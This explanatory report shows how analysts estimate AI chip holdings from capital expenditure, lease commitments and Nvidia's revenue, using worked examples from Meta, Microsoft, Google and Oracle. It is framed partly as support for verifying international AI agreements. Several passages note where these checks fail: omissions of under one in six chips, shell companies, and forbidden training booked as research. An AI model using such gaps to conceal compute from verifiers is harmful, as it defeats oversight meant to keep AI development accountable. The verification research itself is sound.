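# Estimating AI compute holdings from capital expenditure, depreciation and lease disclosures

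## What company accounts record and what a count of AI chips needs

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and the Trainium. Few companies publish how many of these chips they own or use. But listed companies must publish accounts, which show what they spent on equipment, what rent they have promised to pay and, for chip makers, what they earned from selling chips. Analysts use these figures to estimate the number of chips. Investors and economists want these estimates, which could also help to check what an AI developer declares about its computing power.

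Suppose a developer declares that its chips run only a weather model and the chatbot it already sells. The declared chips may be running something else, or the developer may have left some chips out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking for these as separate tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the declared uses are what the developer claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centers. The paper bases this distinction on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether nuclear declarations are "correct" and "complete". Financial statements can help with completeness but help very little with correctness, because no accounting rule requires a company to report what it runs on its computers.

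A count of chips needs to be complete because other checks depend on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, would require operators of chip clusters to declare their workloads and would have some of them re-run as confirmation. Re-running declared workloads cannot reveal a chip that the operator never declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore put locating the chips before checking their use. In the "compute accounting" they describe, a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the data center then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The remainder is the total chip-hours available minus those in the register, so the argument fails if the total is too small.

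A fairly small omission can be enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula by which a cloud provider would work out a customer's use:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A developer that has 120,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs but declares only 100,000 is hiding one chip in six. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the 20,000 undeclared chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran for 90 days at 30 percent of that peak. That is about nine times the roughly 10²⁵ operations that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives for training one of the most powerful systems of 2024.

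### Four relations to a chip

The phrase "all the chips it has" hides a difficulty, since a company can "have" a chip in several ways. It can own the chip. It can lease it, which means holding the right to use that particular chip for a period. It can buy a cloud service that runs on the chip without having any claim to that chip rather than another. And it can decide what the chip computes. For a university department with a server in the basement the four coincide. For the largest AI developers they mostly come apart: OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress.)

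US accounting rules distinguish a lease from a service by who controls the asset, according to *3.2 Definition of a Lease* by the accounting firm Deloitte. A contract contains a lease if it concerns an identified asset, the customer gets substantially all the economic benefits of using that asset, and the customer has the right to direct its use. Otherwise it is a service. Deloitte lists cloud computing among the ambiguous cases. A provider that is free to run a customer's work on any rack in the building is selling a service, but one that reserves a particular cluster for a customer who decides how to use it has probably granted a lease. By Deloitte's reading, a customer with a lease must put an asset and a liability on its balance sheet. The same computing power may therefore appear differently in a customer's accounts depending on the contract.

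In accounting, a company can have the right to "direct the use" of a chip without deciding what the chip computes. A cloud company that leases a rack and sells time on it directs the use of the rack by choosing to sell the time, even though the rack runs its customer's code.

Even who decides how chips are used can be unclear. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host AI developers' models on their platforms and sell access to them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the developer earns money from the chips involved but may be unable to move them to research. The physical arrangement is much the same for Anthropic and OpenAI, but their accounting has differed. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from the Microsoft-hosted products and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI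 follows each company's own accounting and estimates that this choice may change its figures for these developers by 10 to 25 percent.

### What the statements and their notes contain

The three relevant financial statements are the balance sheet, which shows what a company owns and owes at a point in time; the income statement, which shows what it made and spent over a period; and the cash flow statement, which shows the money that moved in and out over that period (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement*, 2007). Notes to the statements explain the accounting choices and break down some of the totals.

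If a company buys a rack of servers for, say, $4 million, the purchase affects all three financial statements. The cash flow statement shows $4 million going out as part of capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. On the balance sheet, equipment rises by $4 million. The income statement records the cost gradually, as a yearly charge called depreciation that is spread over the rack's useful life. With a five-year life, depreciation is $800,000 a year, so after two years the rack's net value on the balance sheet is $2.4 million, although it still contains the same number of chips. Gross property and equipment, the original cost of everything still on the books, is therefore usually a better starting point for counting chips than the net figure.

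A tenant that leases equipment or a building for more than a year generally records a "right-of-use" asset and a matching liability for the rent it owes. Leases of 12 months or less can stay off the balance sheet, as Deloitte explains. Recorded leases are either finance leases or operating leases. In a finance lease, the tenant in effect takes over most of the asset, for example by holding it for most of its useful life, and the accounts look much like those of a purchase with borrowed money. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting, with a level rental cost in each period. Some companies include finance leases in the capex figure they announce and others leave them out, so two firms with identical chips can report different capex.

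Commitments to future leases and purchases appear only in the notes to the accounts. If a company has signed a lease but has not yet received the building or servers, its balance sheet shows neither an asset nor a liability. The same is true of purchase commitments, which are binding promises to buy goods or services later and include contracts for years of cloud capacity. For a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), these notes may be a better guide than the balance sheet to the computing power it will have in two years.

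### A common unit

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing capacity, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Each GPU of Nvidia's later GB200 type counts as 2.53 H100e, so a rack of 72 counts as about 182 H100e. The unit uses only the peak speed in the chips' specifications. It leaves out memory, the network between the chips and how much of the time they are busy, so two fleets with the same H100e total may do rather different amounts of useful work.

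### One rack in four sets of books

A chain of contracts can separate the owner of that 72-GPU rack from its user. For example, a special-purpose vehicle, a legal entity that exists only to own and finance certain assets, borrows money and buys the rack for $4 million. It leases the rack for several years to a neocloud, a specialist company that rents out AI chips. The neocloud sells the capacity to a hyperscaler under a three-year contract. The hyperscaler resells it as a cloud service to a privately held developer, which uses it to train a model.

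| Party | Relation to the rack | What its books contain |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose vehicle | Owns it | Equipment at $4 million, yearly depreciation, the loan, and rent as income. If the lease passes on most of the rack's value, a claim to future rent replaces the equipment. |
| Neocloud | Leases it | A right-of-use asset and a lease liability, the cost of the lease, and revenue from the hyperscaler. No equipment purchase. |
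| Hyperscaler | Buys capacity on it | A purchase commitment in a note and an expense as it uses the capacity, or a right-of-use asset and a liability if the contract contains a lease. Revenue from the developer. |
| Developer | Decides what it computes | A cloud bill, and perhaps a commitment to pay further bills. No chips. |

An analyst could count this rack four times even if all four companies kept accurate accounts. The vehicle reports it as equipment, the neocloud as a leased asset and the hyperscaler as contracted capacity, and the developer may include it when announcing how much computing power it has secured. Adding these together gives 288 GPUs, or about 729 H100e, but the rack contains only 72 GPUs, or about 182 H100e.

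Dollar figures add further error, because a rental price covers power, the building, staff and profit as well as the hardware. Epoch AI quotes August 2025 surveys by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a GB200 rented for $3.30 an hour. At that rate, a three-year contract for all 72 GPUs in a rack costs about $6.2 million. An analyst who divided the hyperscaler's commitment by the purchase price per GPU would count about 112 GPUs instead of 72.

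An analyst can just as easily undercount by adding up only the equipment purchases of listed companies. The count is then zero, because the neocloud bought no equipment, the hyperscaler bought a service, and the vehicle and the developer are private and publish nothing. The count returns to 72 if the neocloud controls the vehicle in a way that requires it to merge the vehicle's accounts into its own, which depends on US accounting rules for variable interest entities.

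The chip maker's accounts also record the sale, and only once, so sellers' revenue is a good guard against double counting. However, the seller's direct customer may be a firm that assembles servers rather than the eventual user. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 unusually describes a customer of its customers, "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from them. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

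The analyst needs a rule that assigns each rack to exactly one party. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), which covers ownership and not use, applies a deliberately informal rule. It credits a technology company with chips held through a joint venture or special-purpose vehicle, and a cloud company with chips it rents to a developer. Under that rule, the rack would most likely be assigned to the neocloud. The developer would be credited with none of it, so the rule is sensible for a table of owners but can't be used to check the developer's declaration.

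Parts of this chain exist. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got GPUs through an arrangement much like the first link. *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg 2026) describes three agreements under which entities of the investment firm Valor lease GPUs to an xAI subsidiary for close to $20 billion over their terms, with a guarantee from SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. On paper, the subsidiary had sold the chips to Valor and leased them back. But SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips, so the transaction was a "failed" sale and Valor was in substance a lender. SpaceX therefore records about $9 billion as debt on its balance sheet. If PwC had reached the opposite conclusion about control, the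 chips would have appeared in a different place in SpaceX's accounts, even though their location and use would have been the same.

### Who makes these estimates

Most people who read these disclosures closely do so for reasons other than counting chips. Investors want to know whether the spending will pay off, and credit raters want to know whether a company can meet its obligations, including those off its balance sheet. In September 2026, the rating agency Moody's put such AI-related obligations at about $2.8 trillion for five companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). A Chinese-language account, 杨's *警示AI信用风险*, breaks this total into more than $1 trillion of leases on data centers not yet built, $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments and $137 billion of guarantees.

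The US Federal Reserve examined the same question in November 2026, out of concern about who would bear the losses if demand for AI fell short. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started at seven firms, the same five plus Broadcom and Nvidia. It also found more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the Fed's caution that these sums are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it is the firms' own leases and orders, and about 4 percent is guarantees for other companies.

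That breakdown is encouraging for counting chips, because an order for a company's own use is better evidence of future capacity than a guarantee that may never come due. But the totals cannot be converted directly into a chip count, because they mix buildings with equipment and can include the same capacity twice. Meta, for example, buys cloud capacity from other hyperscalers. If one of them leases a data center to serve Meta, the sum can include both its lease and Meta's purchase commitment. A credit analyst may be right to include both, because each company owes the money.

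Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on chip sales, owners and users for researchers and policymakers who follow how computing power shapes AI progress. It advises against using its ownership figures to judge a company's assets in the financial sense. Forecasters also need to distinguish owners from users. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, measures computing power in H100-equivalents and divides the world's total once by owner and once by end user.

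Designers of AI agreements have also shown some interest in financial evidence. Wasil and colleagues include "financial intelligence" among ten methods of verification. Their proposal is closer to the policing of money laundering than to reading annual reports. Banks would flag large purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare the flags with customs data. They name shell companies as the obvious way to evade this. Even without any intent to deceive, a purchase through a special-purpose vehicle may not reveal who will use the chips. Baker and colleagues mention open-source information, which would include public accounts, only as a supplement to stronger methods such as monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. The invoices behind the accounts would be far more useful than the published totals, which add all customers' bills together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI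 Chip Exports* would have cloud providers compare each customer's computed use with the accelerator-hours on its bills.

### From money to workload

Getting from a company's accounts to a developer's declaration takes five steps: from money to assets, from assets to chips, from chips to operating capacity, from capacity to user, and from user to workload. Each step requires further information. To get from capital expenditure to server assets, an analyst needs to know how much was spent on land, buildings and power equipment. To get from servers to chips, the analyst needs prices and the share of spending that went on networking and other parts. Purchased chips may still be in storage or waiting for installation, a delay that CoreWeave once put at about three months and later cut to weeks. Chips that are operating may be used by someone other than the company that bought them.

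Epoch AI's estimate for Google at the end of 2025 becomes less certain as it moves from the chips Google owned to the chips one laboratory used. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 5.9 million. Epoch AI allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation, which leaves 3.4 million in service (2.6 to 4.6 million). It estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million). It based that last step on a remark by Google's finance chief, that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business, and on a good deal of guesswork. The top of the range is about 1.4 times the bottom for the chips Google owned, 1.7 times for those in service and 2.5 times for those DeepMind used. The 20,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example would be 0.4 percent of what Google owned.

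The evidence on what each user runs supports only a rough split between research and serving customers. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between the two. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", nearly $17 billion in 2025, which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind was using on the order of 1 million H100e for research and development at the end of that year. Neither figure identifies the models involved. Training a forbidden model for a month produces the same depreciation as training the declared weather model on the same rack for a month and, under a fixed contract, the same cloud bill. A company can book both as research.

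## From capital expenditure to chip purchases

Capital expenditure is one of the earliest figures in a company's accounts to reflect purchases of AI chips. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all reported theirs in October 2026, within a month of the quarter's end. The amounts are so large that a small mistake in method causes a large error in the estimated number of chips. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the $404 billion of 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). At $50,000 for a GPU and its share of the server rack, 1 percent of the 2026 total would buy 158,000 GPUs.

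### What companies count as capex

Companies' capex figures all include the cash flow statement's line for purchases of property and equipment, but they differ in what they add for leased property.

Alphabet's capex for the third quarter of 2026, $51.4 billion, includes only the cash it paid for property and equipment, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's capex also includes the principal it repays on its finance leases. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US regulator for the first quarter, gives capex of $19.84 billion, made up of $19.00 billion of purchases and $0.84 billion of lease principal.

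Microsoft also includes finance leases, but it counts new leases instead of repayments on old ones. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported quarterly capex of $41 billion, finance leases of $5.6 billion and cash payments of $35.8 billion for property and equipment. It also appears to count equipment when it arrives. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超預期* (2026), a Chinese news report on the following quarter, Microsoft attributes part of the gap between capex and cash payments to the time between receiving goods and paying for them.

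The treatment of finance leases can change reported capex substantially. Suppose a company takes a data center worth $6 billion on a 20-year finance lease. Under Microsoft's definition, capex rises by $6 billion in the quarter when the lease starts. Under Meta's, it rises by an average of $300 million a year for 20 years, and under Alphabet's it never rises. None of this money is spent on chips. Microsoft described its $5.6 billion of leases as primarily for large data-center sites, so an analyst counting chips should subtract them.

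The latest figures for these three companies are:

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | What the figure includes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | Cash purchases | A further $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Purchases and new finance leases | More than $50 billion in the next quarter, about $170 billion for 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | Cash purchases and repaid lease principal | $135–145 billion for 2026 |

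Rijo calculates the Alphabet forecast as the amount the company must spend to meet its plan for the year. Microsoft's forecast comes from 陆 (2026), *微软最新财报出炉*, and Meta's from Gerut. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so its forecast implies $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter. Alphabet's quarterly capex has more than doubled in a year, from $24.0 billion.

In April 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's capital spending as the highest of any hyperscaler and put Oracle's, the lowest in the group, at about $35 billion for the four quarters to November 2025. For both companies, an analyst can compare the cash flow line for purchases of property and equipment with Alphabet's figure.

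Under any of these definitions, capex leaves out computing power that a company buys as a service. Some of the outside capacity Microsoft expected in the September quarter arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If Microsoft was buying that capacity as a service, the delay left it with less computing power than planned but did not change its capex.

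### When the money moves

A company often pays for equipment weeks or months after receiving it. At the end of March 2026, Meta owed $16.0 billion for property and equipment that it had already recorded as its own, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. Over those 12 months, it acquired about $6.7 billion more property and equipment than it paid for. Its capex over the same period was roughly $78 billion, so measuring the year's purchases by cash payments would understate them by about 8 percent.

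The error can be much larger in a single quarter. Meta's property and equipment, net of depreciation, grew by $18.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Depreciation reduced the total by $5.7 billion, and Meta moved another $1.5 billion of data-center assets to a separate category because it planned to dispose of them. Adding these back gives about $25.5 billion of new assets, a third more than the $19.0 billion Meta paid in cash. The estimate is rough because it includes new finance leases and ignores smaller disposals.

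Meta's capex jumped to $31 billion in the second quarter. If Meta paid all $16.0 billion of its unpaid bills that quarter, about half of the capex went on things it already had in March. An analyst who dated the chips by the payments would date many of them a quarter too late. Deposits paid before delivery would make chips appear too early.

After chips arrive, companies can record them as construction in progress until they are running. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft cut the time between a new GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly 50 percent in its largest regions. A delay estimated from 2025 data may therefore be too long for 2026.

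### The formula and its inputs

The standard calculation is short:

chips = capex × share spent on servers × accelerators' share of server cost ÷ price per chip

An analyst can take capex directly from the financial statements but has to find the other inputs elsewhere. Epoch AI points out that the hyperscalers do not report how much of their capex is for AI or how much goes on AI chips.

The best recent evidence on the server share comes from Microsoft, which divides its capex into long-lived assets, such as buildings, and short-lived assets, which are mainly CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs. According to 财联社, short-lived assets made up about half of capex in the September quarter of 2025, about 66 percent in the next three quarters and about 75 percent in the September quarter of 2026. Between the two September quarters, total capex rose by 30 percent, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion,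 while spending on short-lived assets rose by more than 90 percent, from about $17.5 billion to about $33.9 billion. Scaling up a 2025 chip estimate in line with total capex would have missed most of this increase.

Part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. 陆 reports that the latest short-lived spending included higher memory and storage costs. Not all of this equipment is for AI, either. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that the short-lived half of Microsoft's capex in the September quarter of 2025 also paid for replacing old servers and networking equipment.

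Microsoft's percentages also need adjusting before an analyst applies them to other companies, because they are shares of a total that includes leased data centers. In the quarter to June 2026, two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion capex was about $27 billion. If the total excluded the $5.6 billion of finance leases, the same $27 billion would be about 77 percent of it. Meta's capex excludes the value of new leases, so 77 percent would be the better figure for a company that uses Meta's definition and has Microsoft's mix of spending.

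The next input, the accelerators' share of server cost, depends on two things: how much of the server budget goes on AI servers, and how much of an AI server's cost is the chips. There is little public evidence on the first. For the second, many analysts could start with Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and had to estimate the cost of those whose owners had not reported it. Their formula starts with the price of the chips and applies three factors:

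hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, including the switches that connect its chips. It is an average for three older Nvidia GPUs, the P100, V100 and A100, for which researchers could compare the price of a single GPU with that of a complete server. The values ranged from 1.54 to 1.69. The factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, at an assumed 19 percent of the final cost (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). Together, the two factors imply that chips make up about half the cost of the hardware.

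The last factor, 0.85, is a 15 percent discount for buying in bulk, and it is the least certain of the three. Pilz and colleagues chose it mainly because it brought their estimates closest to reported costs, though they cite evidence of much larger discounts, about 33 percent for Microsoft and nearly 50 percent for a US national laboratory. Epoch AI uses a smaller discount, based on SemiAnalysis's finding that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less than neoclouds for recent Nvidia servers. The SemiAnalysis figure is relative to what neoclouds pay, whereas the others are relative to public prices.

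In its work on CoreWeave, Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU for purchases in late 2025. It also says that GB200 racks, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU. These figures are hard to reconcile with the factors of 1.64 and 1.23. If the chip alone cost $30,000, applying both factors would bring the cost per GPU, including its share of the server and network, to about $60,500 before any discount.

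### Meta's first quarter of 2026

Meta buys most of its AI computing hardware from Nvidia, which makes this method easier to apply to Meta than to many other companies. The table below gives a low and a high estimate of Meta's chip purchases in its first quarter, with every input chosen to push the estimate in that direction.

| Step | Low case | High case | High case ÷ low case |
|---|---|---|---|
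| Starting amount | $19.0 billion | $25.5 billion | 1.3 |
| Servers and networking | 50%, or $9.5 billion | 75%, or $19.1 billion | 2.0 |
| AI servers and their networking | 60%, or $5.7 billion | 90%, or $17.2 billion | 3.0 |
| AI chips alone | 49.6%, or $2.8 billion | 49.6%, or $8.5 billion | 3.0 |
| Divided by price per chip | $38,000, or 74,000 chips | $25,500, or 335,000 chips | 4.5 |

The starting amounts are the cash Meta paid and the estimate above of what it received. The server shares are assumptions based on Microsoft's, which it reported as about half in the September quarter of 2025 and three-quarters a year later. The 60 and 90 percent for AI servers are guesses. The chips' share is 1 ÷ (1.64 × 1.23) in both cases because the table leaves out any error in those factors, which would widen the range. The assumed chip price is $40,000 less a 5 percent discount in the low case and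 $30,000 less 15 percent in the high case.

Meta's asset note suggests that the top of the range is unlikely. The original cost of Meta's in-service servers and network equipment rose by $7.9 billion during the quarter. That fits the low case, in which Meta acquired $9.5 billion of this equipment. The high case of $19.1 billion would require roughly all of the $10.5 billion increase in construction in progress to be servers and network equipment too. But Meta describes construction in progress as mostly data centers, network infrastructure and servers, and it was constructing many buildings at the time.

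The bottom of the range is probably too low, for a different reason. The cost factors come from GPUs that Nvidia launched between 2016 and 2020, and the low case implies a total of about $77,000 per GPU, including the server and networking. Epoch AI's figure for a GB200 rack is less than $50,000 per GPU. Pilz and colleagues themselves put the hardware of Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, at $7 billion for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or $35,000 per chip with all hardware included. The $30,000 to $40,000 often quoted for a GPU may already include part of the server's cost, in which case the formula counts that part twice.

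For new equipment, it seems better to skip the separate chip price and divide spending on AI servers by the per-GPU price of a complete rack. At $50,000 per GPU, the same two cases give 114,000 and 344,000 GPUs. This method removes two uncertain steps, but the analyst must know roughly which chip generation the company was buying. The generation also affects capacity, since one GB200 GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If all of these GPUs were of the GB200 type, they would be equivalent to about 290,000 and 870,000 H100s.

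A range of 4.5 to 1 also overstates the uncertainty in one way, because it assumes that every input errs in the same direction. If each pair of inputs in the table were a 90 percent range and the errors were independent, the combined 90 percent range would be only about 2.1 to 1. Real errors are partly correlated. For example, a quarter in which Meta received many AI racks would probably have a high server share, a high AI share and a large unpaid bill together.

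The low case matters most for checking a declaration. Suppose a company with these accounts declared that it had bought 60,000 GPUs in the quarter. Even the lowest estimate, 74,000, is higher than that, so an inspector could reasonably ask what the rest of the money had bought. But if the company had bought 180,000 and declared 150,000, capex would give no reason for suspicion. The method can detect only a very large omission, and even then the company could explain the gap if it had spent unusually heavily on ordinary servers.

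### Epoch AI's check for 2025

Epoch AI uses capex mainly to check another method, which divides Nvidia's revenue among its buyers. That method attributes about 13 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Meta and about 21 percent to Microsoft. Epoch AI's estimates from capex are about 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. Both are about 15 percent lower than the first method's figures, a small gap compared with the ranges above. Epoch AI considers the two sets of figures consistent, though it describes its capex calculation as a sketch and has left a full model for later.

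The two methods are not entirely independent. Analysts had estimated Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 11 percent in 2024. When Epoch AI assumed the same share for 2025, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia appeared to fall, which seemed wrong when AI was presumably driving Meta's spending up. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13 percent, although the direct calculation from capex gave about 11 percent.

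Epoch AI says $10 billion was about 5 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, which implies a total of about $200 billion. Meta's 11 to 13 percent of that total would be about $22 billion to $26 billion, or 31 to 36 percent of its $72 billion of capex that year. For Microsoft, the same calculation gives 33 to 38 percent of about $110 billion of capex.

If Nvidia's share of Meta's spending was the same in early 2026 as in 2025, Meta bought between $5.8 billion and $9.2 billion of Nvidia equipment in the first quarter. At $50,000 per GPU, that is roughly 116,000 to 184,000 GPUs. This is another reason to doubt the high case, although Nvidia's share may have grown since 2025, as the share spent on short-lived equipment did at Microsoft. The estimate also leaves out Meta's custom chips and its purchases from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

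### Amazon, Google and Oracle

The method works much less well for Amazon. According to Epoch AI, a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to retail infrastructure such as warehouses. If that share could be anywhere from 25 to 45 percent, then 55 to 75 percent of capex would be left for data centers and everything else. The high estimate would be about 1.4 times the low one even before the analyst separated servers from buildings.

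Amazon is also not known to have sold its own chips, Trainium and Inferentia, to outside customers, so they have no market price to divide spending by. Total capex can still show that Amazon is building on a very large scale, but not how many AI chips it bought.

Using the wrong price per chip can badly distort a count, as Google's TPUs illustrate. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on the TPU chips themselves in 2025 and received roughly 2 million, at a little over $6,000 each. An analyst with the correct spending figure who divided it by an Nvidia price of $35,000 would count about 360,000 chips, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. Google pays for the chips' manufacture and for the work of its design partner, Broadcom, whereas the price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's considerable profit.

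Even an analyst who knew the right prices would have to divide Google's capex between TPU and Nvidia hardware. Google's capex was about $18 billion higher than Meta's in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks Google spent significantly more than that difference on TPU data centers. Google could therefore have bought fewer Nvidia GPUs than Meta despite its higher capex, as analysts believe it did. Many other splits would fit the accounts equally well.

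In 2026, Google began selling complete TPU systems to customers, which further complicates estimates based on capex. Companies normally record goods they intend to sell as inventory rather than capex. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026, and Rijo notes that its results did not explain why. If the increase consists mostly of TPU systems awaiting sale, an estimate of the chips Google will use itself should exclude it, but an estimate of all the AI chips Google held at the end of September should include it.

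Unlike Amazon, Oracle spends nearly all of its capex on equipment. It leases its data centers, and it told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex was for revenue-generating equipment, not for land, buildings or power. This removes most of the uncertainty from the first step of the formula. But comparing Oracle's total capex with that of companies that build their own data centers understates its relative equipment purchases. Oracle's $35 billion was about half of Meta's $72 billion. If 90 percent of Oracle's capex and 55 percent of Meta's went on equipment, Oracle would have spent $31.5 billion on it, about 80 percent of Meta's $39.6 billion.

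Epoch AI corrects for this, though by less. The ratio of total capex would give Oracle about 6 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI raises this to between 7 and 8 percent. It then compares the result with Oracle's largest project, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. A 7 to 8 percent share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. It is plausible that one site received about half of these purchases, since OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer and Oracle had other AI customers to serve.

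Analysts can also use capex to check reports of chip purchases. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene. That is $100,000 per GPU, at least twice the per-GPU cost that Epoch AI considers typical for a complete rack, so the chips should have cost about $20 billion. By April 2026, Oracle's total capex was still too small for it to have spent $40 billion on Nvidia equipment for one project. Epoch AI suggests that the figure may have included other equipment or a later expansion of the site. Total capex sets an upper limit on what a company has paid for chips, without any assumptions about discounts or the share of capex spent on servers. The limit does not apply to chips that the company rents or has not yet paid for.

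## Dividing chip sellers' revenue among buyers

A chip seller's revenue limits what all its buyers together can have paid it, just as total capex limits what one buyer can have spent on chips. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from its data-center business. Nearly all of the data-center revenue comes from AI hardware, so analysts usually start with it rather than capex. Dividing that revenue among buyers is hard because Nvidia rarely names its customers.

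For its AI Chip Owners dataset, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker sold, gives each large buyer a share, and corrects for the lower prices that large buyers pay. It repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to get a range.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI published a simple version of this calculation in 2024. Nvidia's data-center business took in about $111 billion between early 2022 and July 2024. Epoch AI attributed about $96 billion of this to the H100 and $15 billion to the older A100. It estimated that chips made up 81 to 86 percent of the $96 billion, and most of the rest was networking equipment. That leaves about $80 billion for chips, which would buy 2.7 million H100s at $30,000 each. The A100s add the equivalent of about 0.3 million H100s, for a total of roughly 3 million.

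The price was the least certain input. Epoch AI allowed for $20,000 to $40,000 per H100, which alone changes the estimate from 4 million H100s to 2 million.

A single average chip price no longer works because the mix of chips changes too quickly. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI now estimates sales of each chip type separately.

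The share spent on networking also changes. In its *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia reported computing revenue of $60 billion for the quarter to April 2026, up 77 percent from a year earlier, and networking revenue of $15 billion, nearly triple. Computing's share of data-center revenue therefore fell from about 87 percent to 80 percent. An analyst who kept using the old share would count about 9 percent too many chips.

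### Nvidia's figures for its largest buyers

Until early 2026, Nvidia gave only rough percentages of data-center revenue for its largest buyers. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's term "large cloud service providers" to mean the five hyperscalers without Meta. In May 2026, Nvidia began publishing a dollar figure for a category called Hyperscale, which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and recalculated earlier quarters to match. Three months later, Nvidia moved one more company into the category and revised the figures again.

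| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale share, May 2026 version | Hyperscale share, August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers: roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers: about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers: just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers: about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Top five customers: slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

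Epoch AI made its estimates in April 2026, when it had only the statements in the second column. It assumed that the five hyperscalers made up 53 percent of data-center revenue in the January 2026 quarter, which is close to Nvidia's May figure of 54 percent. The May figures average about 55 percent for the fiscal year to January 2026, also close to Epoch AI's estimate.

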